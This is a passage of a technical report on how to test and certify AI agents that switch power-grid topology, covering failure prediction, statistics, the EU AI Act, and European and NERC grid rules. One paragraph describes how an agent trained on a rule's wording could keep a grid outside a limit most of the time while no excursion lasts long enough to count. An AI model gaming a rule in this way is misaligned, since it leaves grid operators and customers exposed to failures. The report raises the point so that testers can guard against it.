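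The best program sorted grid states into four groups: those that would survive and those that would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. It assigned the right group 82% of the time and distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time. It distinguished survival from failure equally well on data from a separate set of scenarios.

The warnings were weakest when an operator would have had the most time to use them. For states 25 minutes before a failure, the program estimated a 38% chance of survival on average. Lehna and colleagues point out that a single sudden outage can bring the grid down, and no predictor can detect that in the readings beforehand.

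The 87% also comes from data in which half of the states led to failure, whereas failures are much rarer in operation. Suppose one state in 1,000 comes shortly before a failure, and the program classifies 87% of each kind of state correctly. In 100,000 states, it would detect 87 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 12,987 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. At one prediction every five minutes, that is about 37 false alarms a day. The true number of false alarms would probably be lower, because Lehna and colleagues took their examples of survival from heavily loaded moments, which are harder to classify than a quiet night.

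A predictor also has to match the agent it monitors. About 60% of the learned agents' failures belonged to a group marked by many changed substations, compared with 10% of the do-nothing agent's. The identity of the agent was one of the predictor's 20 most useful inputs. A developer who retrains the agent therefore has to retest the predictor.

Later work has built such predictors into larger systems. CORDIS reports that the AI4REALNET project improved failure prediction with graph networks, but gives no accuracy figures. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, presents the project's open-source assistant. It offers failure prediction and uncertainty estimates as alarm functions, and has releases planned until March 2027.

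### The price of a false alarm

How readily an agent should raise an alarm depends on the relative cost of a false alarm and a missed failure. Grid2Op's line-specific alerts, with their +2 for a flagged failure and −10 for an unflagged one, make this explicit. By default, according to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, an agent that survives the loss of a line scores +1 if it gave no alert and −1 if it did. For a probability of failure p, an alert has the higher expected score if

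2p − (1 − p) > −10p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/7. The default scores thus reward an alert whenever the risk exceeds about 14%. An operator who considers an unannounced blackout 100 times as costly as a false alarm would want an alert at about 1%.

The 2023 competition used alerts of this type. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes the company's winning entry, which scored 61.13 on alerts, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two agents. The second-placed agent ran the grid slightly better, with an operational score of 61.93 against 61.52, so the alerts helped to decide the result. The alert score combines missed failures and false alarms, so readers can't tell from it how many failures came without warning.

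### How many clean runs

Suppose an agent completes 35 independent 28-day runs, the number and length in the test by Tjhay and colleagues, without a single failure. If its true failure probability per run is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^35. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%.

An agent with no failures in 980 simulated days could therefore still fail about once every eleven months. To show with the same 95% confidence that it fails less than once in ten years, the tester needs about thirty years of failure-free operation, or about 390 runs of 28 days. The factor of three comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. If the agent fails once during testing, the tester needs about 620 runs in total.

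Small samples also make agents hard to compare. The best agents in 2021 completed 16 of 24 weeks, which gives a standard 95% interval of 47% to 82% for the true rate. The winner warned of five of eight failures, which gives an interval of 31% to 86%, so the runner-up's four of eight is no evidence that its alarm was worse.

Alarms become harder to test as agents improve, because there are fewer failures to test them on. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm gives timely warning of at least 90% of failures, a tester needs 29 failures, all with timely warnings, since 0.9^29 is just below 5%. An agent that fails once in ten years would need about 290 simulated years to produce that many. The tester therefore has to provoke failures with harsher disturbances and argue that the alarm would work equally well in milder ones.

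### Why related scenarios count for less

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, but grid simulator runs seldom are. In the 2021 competition, the two best agents had seven of their eight failures in the same weeks. If failures had been spread randomly across the weeks, the agents would have shared two or three. Some weeks are harder than others, so repeating a week with different outages mostly measures the same difficulty.

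A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a test is worth is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ],

where n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs that share a scenario, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose the 390 runs consist of 39 different months with ten runs each, and ρ is 0.5. They are then worth only 71 independent runs, and a clean record shows fewer than one failure in 1.8 years instead of ten. If the 35 runs consist of seven months with five runs each, they are worth about 12, and the upper bound rises from 8% to 23% per run.

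Adding more runs of the same 39 months doesn't help much, because the effective sample size can never exceed 39/0.5, or 78, so the tester needs new months. The formula also doesn't account for errors that all the scenarios share, such as wrong line data in the simulator.

### Averages, worst cases and tails

A tail measure is a compromise between the average and the single worst result. The usual one is conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst x% of runs, for a fixed x.

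Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs. Agent E meets all demand in 95 runs, leaves 100 megawatt-hours unsupplied in each of four runs, and leaves 5,000 unsupplied in one. Agent F leaves 60 megawatt-hours unsupplied in every run.

| Energy not supplied (MWh) | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 54 | 60 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1,080 | 60 |
| Worst run | 5,000 | 60 |

E is better on average and far worse on the other two measures. Using the worst run as a pass mark penalises thorough testing, because the worst result can only stay the same or get worse as the tester adds runs. The tail average avoids this but needs a large sample. The worst 5% of 35 runs is fewer than two runs, while the worst 5% of 400 is 20.

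Tail measures are most useful when there are too many combinations of failures to list, as in a storm. For the loss of a single line, the tester can try every case and apply the pass mark to the worst one.

Planners already use a test that falls between the single outage and the storm in severity. *Assured autonomy* describes the N-1-1 studies of the American grid operator PJM, in which planners remove one component, allow prescribed corrective actions, and then remove another. The same test could be run with an agent making the corrections. The 59 lines of the 36-substation grid give 3,422 ordered pairs of outages for each starting state, which is few enough to try them all.

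### Weighting rare events

A test with many outages finds weaknesses quickly, but its raw failure rate doesn't apply to a normal year. The tester can correct for this by testing each class of event separately and weighting the results:

failures per year = Σ n_k·f_k,

where n_k is how often events of class k happen in a year and f_k is the share of them that the agent fails.

Suppose a grid has five single-line outages a year and one double outage every ten years, and the tester simulates 300 of each. The agent survives every single outage and fails in 60 of the double outages. The upper bound on its failure rate in single outages is 1%, which contributes 5 × 1%, or 0.05 failures a year. Double outages contribute 0.1 × 20%, or 0.02. The total is 0.07 failures a year, or about one every 14 years, before counting any failures on days without outages. The raw failure rate over all 600 runs is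 10%, but double outages make up half of those runs and only about 2% of the outages on the real grid.

The weights may be the weakest part of the calculation. If double outages are ten times as common as assumed, the total rises to 0.25 failures a year, or one every four years. The weight of a single line can also matter a lot. In Lehna and colleagues' data, the loss of one line caused 4,057 of the 39,635 failures, about a tenth, usually within three steps and with no remedy available to the agent. Every agent would have looked better against an opponent that picked this line less often. They attribute these failures to a design error in the test grid and suggest allowing agents to cut off some customers.

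The ISO/IEC draft mentions splitting failures into stages when they are too rare to simulate directly. On a grid, a tester could first estimate how often any line exceeds 95% of its limit, then restart many simulations from those states to estimate how often a line trips, and restart again from the states with a tripped line to estimate how often the grid fails. If the three shares are 1/10, 1/20 and 1/5, the overall probability of failure is their product, 1/1,000, and a few hundred runs per stage are enough to estimate it.

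### Choosing the numbers

The do-nothing baseline is the lowest pass mark worth considering. In the experiment by Lehna and colleagues, doing nothing failed in 99% of the weekly runs, and the better topology agent failed in 69%. The agent easily beats the baseline, but its failure rate is still too high for it to be installed.

A rule-based expert or an exhaustive simulation is a more demanding baseline. Liu and Tian tested their predictor as part of a controller that chooses redispatch and reconnection actions after one or two lines fail. The grid failed in 53.3% of episodes with no action, 12.2% with the predictor and 11.1% when the controller used the simulator itself, so the predictor prevented 97% as many failures as the simulator. The percentages fit a test of 90 episodes. If that was the sample size, the predictor and the simulator differed by one failure, and a 95% interval for the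 predictor's failure rate runs from 7% to 21%. The results are good evidence that the predictor is better than doing nothing, but they can't show that it is as good as the simulator.

Alarms also need a baseline. One of Grid2Op's example agents, published by RTE (2023), simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack and raises alerts for the lines whose loss would be worst. A learned alarm adds value only if it outperforms this agent.

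Comparing the agent with how operators run the grid today is the most relevant test and the hardest to carry out, because operators would have to work through the same episodes with the same remedies available. If operators may disconnect a few customers to keep the rest supplied and the agent may not, the comparison measures the difference in permitted actions rather than how well each manages the grid.

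The ISO/IEC draft describes how to set thresholds but gives no numbers. The developer has to set and justify them before the assessment, based on the task, the circumstances of use and existing good practice. Under the draft, a threshold can limit the drop in performance under unusual conditions, the share of test cases that fail, or the estimated probability of a failure. After installation, the developer has to repeat the assessment regularly with the same thresholds.

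A limit on the drop in performance needs to be paired with a minimum level of performance, or an agent that never acts could pass. The choice of limit can also determine whether a good agent passes. In the 2023 competition, the score of Artelys' agent fell from 66.24 to 61.74 when it moved to a more realistic simulator. That 6.8% drop would pass a limit of 10% but fail one of 5%.

The draft compares the measured share of failed cases with the threshold and does not require a confidence bound. An agent with no failures in 35 runs would pass a threshold of 1%, although its true failure rate could be 8%. An operator can prevent this by applying the threshold to the upper confidence bound.

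GridData, a European research project that began in June 2025, is developing a broader test framework for software that analyses grid data. Kok and colleagues argue in their first outline that a single test can't validate a machine-learning model whose inputs keep changing. They want developers to monitor the input data, break results down by season and weather, search for worst cases that averages hide, and account for the costs of missed and false warnings. Those costs depend on how much risk the operator is willing to accept. INRIM, the Italian measurement institute, lists good-practice guides for validating such software among the project's objectives.

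The full test reports are due in May 2028. The outline applies the framework to forecasts of overloads, not to agents that act. An agent's actions change the grid that produces its next inputs, so its developers would also need tests over whole episodes.

Tjhay and colleagues likewise leave the thresholds for their measures to be set with decision-makers. A researcher can calculate how many runs a mark of one failure in ten years requires, but whether that is rare enough depends on who loses supply, for how long, and what the operator achieves today. An operator could begin with a short list, agreed before any test:

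| Requirement | Example of a pass mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | Fewer than one failure in ten years, at 95% confidence | 390 independent 28-day runs without a failure |
| Loss of any single line | No failure that the expert rule avoids | Every line, at every hour of representative days |
| Storms | A limit on average energy not supplied in the worst 5% of runs | At least 400 different storms |
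| Warnings | Timely warning of 90% of failures, at 95% confidence | 29 provoked failures, all with timely warnings |
| False alarms | No more than one a day | The same runs as for ordinary operation |

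## What European AI law and AI standards require

An operator can choose its own pass mark, but the European Union's AI Act may also require evidence that an agent is robust. The Act came into force in August 2024 and sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Most duties apply to the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. A grid operator that builds and uses its own agent is both the provider and the deployer.

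Some grid agents probably do not meet the legal test for high-risk AI, which is narrower than researchers often assume. Tjhay and colleagues describe relieving overloaded lines as a high-risk task, and Sarmas, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *A federated Artificial Intelligence testing and experimentation facility*, write that energy systems in general are classified as high-risk.

### Is the agent a safety component?

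Article 6 of the Act refers to a closed list of high-risk uses in Annex III. One entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. These systems are listed because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt society and the economy, according to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble.

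The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the entry applies only if the organisation using the system is a "critical entity", which national governments identify under a separate directive. Transmission grid operators can be critical entities, but they don't have to tell suppliers whether they are. A developer can build the agent to the high-risk requirements anyway, and an operator can write those requirements into the contract without giving a reason.

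*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

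A topology agent arguably counts as a safety component. An agent that relieves overloads in real time reduces the danger of sagging lines and cascading failures, and one that operates switches by itself could cause a cascade if it malfunctioned. Similarly, the European Commission counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not one that only analyses traffic flow.

The argument against classing the agent as a safety component is that protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line with or without an agent, and the Commission tells providers to consider such backups. On this view, the agent only keeps the service running and saves money on redispatch. The Commission also accepts that a system can affect the grid without being a safety component. Its example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances, where an error could disrupt the electricity supply but has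 no direct link to physical harm.

The argument from backups is weaker than it looks, because disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but not necessarily the grid.

The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page leave it unclear whether a topology agent is high-risk. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. A system that predicts outages and warns the control room is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. A topology agent has a similar purpose to the first system, but the grid may depend on it as little as on the second.

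The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the test in the European Commission's draft guidelines "a narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. But the Commission published the draft in May 2026, two months before the Act was amended. The draft concentrates on whether a system directly protects infrastructure, so a provider who relied on it alone could overlook the amended Act's explicit rule about systems whose failure would endanger people. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026 and will not be binding, although authorities will use them as a starting point.

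| Intended purpose of the system | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Forecast demand | Not high-risk |
| Warn of a possible outage, as one of several precautions | Not high-risk |
| Cut redispatch costs on a grid that is already secure | Not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Recommend switching actions to relieve overloads | Unclear |
| Carry out those actions itself | High-risk |

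Only the forecast and the warning come directly from the Commission's examples. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines, so the same neural network could be high-risk in one product and not in another. Dividing an agent into modules doesn't avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission assesses modules as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

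### Does human approval change the answer?

The European Commission considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and so cannot take the system out of Annex III. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk classification.

Human involvement can matter for an exemption. A provider may exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects departures from past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly, and a topology agent meets none of them easily:

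- Scoring or ranking options is more than a procedural task.
- Proposing a substantially different solution from the operator's plan is more than an improvement.
- Choosing a new action is different from comparing a decision with earlier ones.
- A specific recommendation is not preparation, because it "plays a decisive role" in the decision.

Tjhay and colleagues describe a use case in which the operator receives a recommended action with its predicted effect and a confidence level, then accepts it or looks for another. Because the system recommends a specific action, the exemption for preparatory tasks would not apply.

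Operator review may be part of the reason several of the Commission's electricity examples fall outside the high-risk category, but those systems give a warning or a forecast, and the operator works out what to do. An agent that picks the switching action is a different kind of system, even if an operator must approve its choice. A provider could still argue that a malfunction would not endanger anyone because the operator can refuse a bad action, but it would need evidence that operators do so in the few minutes available.

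A provider who uses the exemption still has to document the reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

### The demands of Article 15

Article 15 contains the main technical requirements for high-risk systems. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the article's first five paragraphs. They require an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life but contain no numbers. Instead, they require the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

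The provider must state the agent's level of accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. This requirement doesn't mention robustness, so a provider could comply without stating how the agent performs after an outage. For an agent, accuracy could mean either agreement with an expert or the share of days completed, and the two differed widely in the experiment by de Jong and colleagues. The share of days completed is more useful to an operator, provided the provider also reports the do-nothing baseline.

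The robustness rule requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its operating environment. A grid agent's environment includes power lines and meters, so the rule covers both outages and faulty readings. "As possible" sets no clear limit, since a developer can nearly always train longer or add another safeguard. The word "appropriate" in the first paragraph is easier to apply, but the provider still has to choose a threshold and defend it.

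Article 15 requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance. It lists manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model as threats. Under the July amendment, a system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act automatically satisfies these cybersecurity requirements. Meeting those conditions doesn't show that the system is robust, because an agent with secure data can still fail after an ordinary outage.

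### Does "resilient" include recovery?

Tjhay and colleagues write that the Act "lacks methodologies to quantify [robustness] or address resilience". They probably mean that the Act gives no method for assessing resilience, which is correct. The Act does not ignore resilience, because Article 15 uses the word "resilient" for both faults and attacks, and they write in their abstract that the Act defines requirements for resilience.

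In Article 15, "resilient" mostly means able to withstand something. A system is resilient against an attempt to alter its outputs if the attempt fails. This is closer to ISO/IEC 22989's definition of robustness than to its definition of resilience, which concerns recovery.

Two passages do extend to recovery. Cybersecurity measures must, where appropriate, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks", and responding and resolving come after an attack has begun. The article also mentions backup plans, which take effect only once something has failed. But it does not limit how far performance may fall or how long it may take to recover.

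### Backups and continued learning

Under Article 15, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", so redundancy is optional. Adding a second copy of the same neural network helps if a server breaks, but both copies will choose the same wrong action if they receive the same false reading. A rule-based controller with a separate source of data protects against more types of failure.

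Recital 75 suggests mechanisms that let a system stop safely when it detects an anomaly or leaves set operating limits. For a topology agent, the limit might be the largest number of simultaneous outages in its training. But a power grid may fail if nobody acts, so stopping is not always safe. Stopping halfway through a sequence of switching actions may also leave the grid in a worse topology than it started with. A tester can measure this risk by stopping the agent at random steps, handing control to the backup, and counting how often the grid then fails.

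For systems that keep learning after installation, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. A topology agent can easily create this kind of feedback loop, because its own switching affects the grid states from which it learns. If it stops splitting a particular substation after a few early failures, it collects no new data on that split and can't discover that a new power line has made the split useful. Testing the neglected actions in simulation would break the loop without putting customers at risk.

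Many published agents stop learning once training ends, but their developers may still retrain them periodically on new data. AESIA includes such planned updates in its discussion of systems that continue to learn.

### Self-assessment and documentation

For some high-risk systems, an independent assessor must check compliance before the system goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require this check, so the provider of a grid agent assesses its own compliance. If the agent also falls under certain other EU product laws, the provider follows the assessment procedure in those laws instead.

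Self-assessment is faster and cheaper, but an agent can then go into use in a control room without any independent check of its test results. An operator who wants such a check has to ask for it in the contract.

The provider must prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities enough information to assess it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. For a topology agent, useful documentation would include the grids and outages used in training, the thresholds, the results for each version, and every known type of failure. AESIA also recommends specifying the hardware, since an agent that meets its time limit on a developer's computer may miss it on a slower one.

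An operator that changes an existing agent's purpose to a high-risk one may become its provider. Under the July amendment, the original developer must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Separately, component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider on what help they will give, but most free and open-source components are exempt. An operator that builds on open-source code may therefore have to produce much of the evidence itself.

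### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because of other EU product laws.

Agents already in service on the starting date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the intended user is a public authority, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A new type of neural network or a much longer list of permitted actions would probably count as a significant change. Retraining the same network on recent data is a less clear case. A provider who expects to retrain every year should settle this with the authorities before relying on the exemption.

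The postponement came partly because the technical standards were late. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The main standard for robustness will be prEN 18229-2, which also covers accuracy. The "pr" marks it as a draft, and in December 2025 AESIA described it as still under development. In July 2026 the EU was still citing delays in the standards as an obstacle.

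Until the standard is ready, a provider can use ISO/IEC 24029 as a guide to good practice, but following it doesn't create the same presumption. The provider has to justify its choice of measures and thresholds.

### Applying the Spanish guideline to a topology agent

AESIA developed its guide through a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision. The guide is not binding, and its worked examples are a detector of false reports and a system for ranking employees for promotion. Its method for assessing robustness has six steps, which could look like this for an agent on the 36-substation grid:

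1. Set the requirements and measures. After the loss of any of the 59 lines for four hours, the agent must avoid every grid failure that a rule-based expert avoids. With ordinary meter faults, the survival rate must stay within 5 percentage points of normal. Each decision must take less than ten seconds.
2. Plan the experiments. The plan could combine a run for every line at every hour of representative days, random samples of meter faults, and a mathematical proof that the agent acts before any line passes its limit.
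3. Run the experiments and record the results, along with the data and the version of the agent.
4. Compare the results with the requirements.
5. Interpret the results together and across versions. A new version may survive longer on average but fail after the loss of a line that the old version could handle.
6. Decide whether the agent is robust enough. If not, return to the step that needs correcting and repeat the process.

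The last step is risky because a developer who repeats the tests often enough may eventually pass by luck. If each version has a 10% chance of passing without being good enough, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The developer can avoid this by reserving a set of scenarios for a single final test.

AESIA separates verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which uses real data to check that it serves its purpose. Recorded grid data alone is not enough to validate an agent because it doesn't show how the grid would have responded to actions other than those taken. The tester has to load the recorded states into a simulator and let the agent act from there.

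The guide also calls for local and global checks, as far as the state of the art for the type of model allows. Local checks around recorded observations are feasible. A global proof for a large neural network may take too long to compute, so the provider will probably have to explain why it is missing and what the other tests cover.

After installation, the provider should supply dashboards that show the robustness measures, and the deployer should train its staff to understand them. If robustness deteriorates, the system should alert the people responsible and shut itself down if they don't respond within a safe time. Under Grid2Op's default rules, an overloaded line trips after two steps, or ten minutes, so the time allowed for a response would have to be shorter than that and leave the backup enough time to act.

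### Where a provider can test

Providers may test Annex III systems in real conditions before release, subject to the Act's safeguards. By 2 August 2027, each EU country must have at least one operational regulatory sandbox, a programme for developing and testing AI under official supervision.

Sarmas and colleagues present EnerTEF, a European test facility for AI in energy. Its five main sites cover different parts of the sector, including the operation of transmission grids. The facility connects physical equipment to digital twins, which are simulations that stay synchronised with the real equipment, and it can produce compliance reports. The paper's three trials cover hydropower forecasting, coordination of small energy resources on distribution networks, and energy use in municipal buildings. These trials don't show how well EnerTEF would test an agent that controls a transmission grid,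 but the facility could give a provider evidence from outside the provider's own laboratory.

### Research measures as legal evidence

No authority has yet approved a set of measures for grid agents, but existing research covers much of Article 15:

| Duty | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Days completed, with the do-nothing baseline | No agreed meaning of accuracy for an agent |
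| Faults on the grid | Tests of every single-line outage | Too many combinations of outages to test them all |
| Faulty readings | Changed actions, lost reward, steps survived | Fault rates may not match the operator's meters |
| Misleading inputs | Tests with a learned adversary | A stronger adversary may exist |
| Manipulated training data | Security records, tests with deliberately altered data | Not covered by tests that alter only the agent's inputs |
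| Feedback loops | The same fixed tests for every new version | No standard measure |
| Recovery | Depth and duration of the fall, energy not supplied | No accepted measure or threshold |

Tjhay and colleagues designed their measures with the Act's conformity assessment in mind, but a provider who used them would still have to justify the test conditions. In the simulation of random faults, for example, a fifth of the faults replace a reading with zero, the rest multiply it by a random factor, and a fault lasts 30 minutes on average. If an operator's meters usually fail for a whole day, the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on that operator's grid.

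The framework also leaves out attacks on the agent's training and neural network. Tjhay and colleagues argue that secure computer systems protect both, and that operators could quickly restore or retrain a damaged agent. That may be a reasonable limit for a research project, but Article 15 explicitly covers manipulated training data and components. The provider would have to document the security measures or test what happens when someone alters the training data.

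Recovery is the hardest part of the article to demonstrate. The research framework measures it, but a provider would have to correct the results for early blackouts. The provider would also have to persuade the authorities that the agent's recovery time is short enough, since neither the Act nor a harmonised standard sets a maximum.

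## What grid operators and reliability authorities accept

The AI Act regulates the agent, but grid rules require the operator to keep flows, voltages and frequency within limits, whether an engineer, a conventional program or a learned agent chose the last switching action. An operator with an overloaded line violates these rules even if its agent has a high robustness score, while one with a fragile agent complies as long as the grid stays secure.

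### Europe's five system states

The EU's main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), usually called the System Operation Guideline, which is binding despite its name. Article 18 defines five states of a transmission grid:

| State | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Normal | Flows, voltages and frequency are within limits, reserves are sufficient, and the grid would stay within limits after any contingency on the operator's list, once remedial actions have taken effect |
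| Alert | Flows and voltages are within limits, but at least one listed contingency would cause a violation even after remedial actions, or there is a problem with reserves or frequency |
| Emergency | A flow, voltage or frequency is outside its limits, the operator has activated part of its defence plan, or essential tools have been unavailable for more than 30 minutes |
| Blackout | The operator's area has lost more than half of its demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes |
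| Restoration | The operator has begun its restoration plan after an emergency or blackout |

This test is more lenient than the simple N-1 rule because it allows for remedial actions. For example, if two parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts and each have a limit of 100, the grid breaks the simple rule because losing one line would put 120 megawatts on the other. Under Article 18, the grid can still be in the normal state if the operator has a remedial action, such as splitting a substation, that would bring the remaining line back within its limit. Otherwise, the grid is in the alert state.

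An agent can therefore affect the grid's classification before it acts. If the only remedy for a possible failure is a switching action that the agent would have to find afterward, the grid is in the normal state only if the agent would find that action. An operator who overestimates the agent will believe the grid is in the normal state when it is in the alert state.

A single unsolved contingency is enough to put a grid in the alert state. Suppose that 4 of the 59 possible line outages on the 36-substation grid would overload another line, and the agent can clear the overload in three of those cases. The grid would withstand 58 of the 59 outages, or 98%, but it would still be in the alert state.

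To match Article 18, the exhaustive N-1 checks that Marchesini and colleagues want in future simulators would have to let the agent respond to each outage. They would also have to use the operator's contingency list, which may include other failures, such as the loss of a busbar.

The grid also enters the emergency state if one of the control room's essential tools fails for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is within its limit. An operator that makes an agent part of such a tool therefore needs a substitute that is ready within 30 minutes. A tester can check this by switching the agent off without notice and measuring how long the staff take to resume the work without it.

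Article 18 helps define when recovery is complete. An agent that clears an overload but leaves the grid unable to withstand the next contingency has moved it from the emergency state to the alert state, not back to normal. The article sets no maximum time for returning to the normal state, so it provides no pass/fail threshold for recovery.

Grid2Op's definition of failure is much stricter than the definition of a blackout in European law, since losing a single load normally ends an episode. A survival rate therefore counts many events as total failures that are not legally blackouts.

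### Operating limits in North America

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard also known as TOP-001-6, uses two kinds of limit. A system operating limit can be as simple as the rating of one line. An interconnection reliability operating limit is a limit whose violation could lead to instability, an uncontrolled break-up of the grid or cascading outages. Three requirements are especially relevant to an agent:

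- The operator must ensure that someone or something assesses the real-time state of the grid at least every 30 minutes.
- If monitoring or an assessment shows that the grid exceeds a system operating limit, the operator must start its plan for correcting the problem, called an Operating Plan.
- The grid must not stay outside an interconnection limit for longer than the time set for that limit, written Tv.

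NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard, adopted in 2005 and since replaced, required the grid to be brought back within these limits as soon as possible and in no more than 30 minutes.

The time available for an ordinary line depends on its ratings. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance with NERC's standards, gives an example of a line with three ratings in its training presentation *System Operating Limits* (2023). The ratings are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA is close to one megawatt in most transmission flows.

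| Rating | Flow the line can carry |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 800 MVA |
| Four hours | 900 MVA |
| 15 minutes | 950 MVA |

Suppose the line carries 700 MVA now, well within its continuous rating, but would carry 930 MVA if a neighbouring line failed. That expected flow can count as exceeding a limit even before the failure happens. After the failure, the operator would have 15 minutes to bring the flow below 900 MVA. If the Operating Plan takes ten minutes, it can wait until then, but if it takes 20, the operator may have to reduce the flow in advance.

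The time limit applies to the whole procedure, not just the agent's calculation. The graph agent that de Jong and colleagues tested needed 16 milliseconds per decision, including its simulation check. If an operator then took 12 minutes to review the recommendation and the switching took another five, the remedy would come two minutes too late. Tests of agents that recommend remedies after an outage should therefore include measured times for review and switching.

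Grid2Op gives each line one flow limit and disconnects the line after two time steps above it. If the limit is 800 MVA, a flow of 850 MVA would disconnect the line in about ten minutes, even if its four-hour rating allows that flow for far longer. The simulator is stricter than the American rules about such overloads, but more lenient in that it ignores what would happen after the next outage.

### Drifting in and out of a limit

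The interconnection limit applies to a "continuous duration", which leaves a loophole for an agent trained on the wording of the rule. If Tv is 30 minutes, an agent could leave the grid outside the limit for six five-minute steps, bring it back for one step and repeat. The grid would be outside the limit 86% of the time, but no excursion would last longer than Tv.

FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) describes this pattern as "drifting in and out" of limits and notes that it did not violate the standards at the time. Under TOP-001-6, the operator would still have to start its Operating Plan each time the limit was exceeded, so the pattern would be unlikely to go unnoticed. But a developer who penalizes an agent only for excursions longer than Tv would reward it for the other 86%. Adding up all the time outside the limit and counting the excursions avoids this.

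The standard requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, but an agent that may act every five minutes can change the topology six times in that interval. An operator who lets an agent act on the grid therefore needs a new assessment after every action.

### Plans written in advance

American rules also assume some advance preparation, which does not fit easily with an agent that invents a switching action on the spot. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-001-6*, operators develop and document Operating Plans before real time, with the aim of having a plan that an operator can follow. Temporary guides for specific situations, including guides based on a real-time assessment, can supplement these plans.

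An agent could fit into such a plan in two ways. It could propose actions the day before, leaving engineers time to check them and write them down. Or the plan could name the agent as a conditional first step. If the agent's recommendation passes the power-flow check within three minutes, the operator carries it out, and otherwise the operator uses redispatch. In the second case, the plan has to leave enough time for redispatch after the agent has failed.

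Evidence of compliance with TOP-001-6 includes dated computer logs, redispatch records and switching schedules. These show when the operator acted and whether the grid returned to within its limits, but not how an agent would perform in other situations. An operator could comply for years while using an agent that has never faced a difficult outage.

### Checking one action against both sets of rules

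The same situation can have quite different consequences under the two sets of rules and in the simulator:

| Situation | Europe | North America | Grid2Op's default rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outage would overload a line, and a remedy would work in time | Normal, if the other conditions hold | Possible exceedance, but the remedy can wait for the outage | No effect |
| One outage would overload a line, and no remedy would work | Alert | The operator may have to act before the outage | No effect |
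| A line is 5% above its continuous rating for 15 minutes | Emergency, unless the operator's limits allow temporary overloads | The Operating Plan must start, and the short-term ratings determine the time available | The line trips |

The tester should check an agent's proposed action using the best available estimate of the grid's state rather than the agent's own observation, because false readings may have led to the proposal. The tester then applies the action, calculates the flows and voltages, and repeats the calculation for every contingency on the operator's list. Wherever a limit is exceeded, the tester adds the remedial actions that would be available in time. Repeating these steps without the agent's action shows whether the action improved the grid's state, left it unchanged or made it worse.

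Grid2Op carries out all the switching in one action at once, but switches in a real substation may have to operate one after another, and Article 18 contains no exception for the time in between. If an action moves three elements to another busbar, there are six possible orders and six different intermediate topologies. The tester needs to find at least one order that is safe at every step.

Labelling every step of an episode this way also distinguishes between agents with the same survival rate, since one may leave the grid in the alert state for 5% of steps and another for 40%.

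### FERC's abandoned definition of resilience

FERC proposed a definition of grid resilience in 2018, but it never became a rule. FERC had just rejected the US energy secretary's proposal to pay power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site. It then opened a proceeding to reach a common understanding of resilience, find out how each regional operator assessed it and decide whether to do more.

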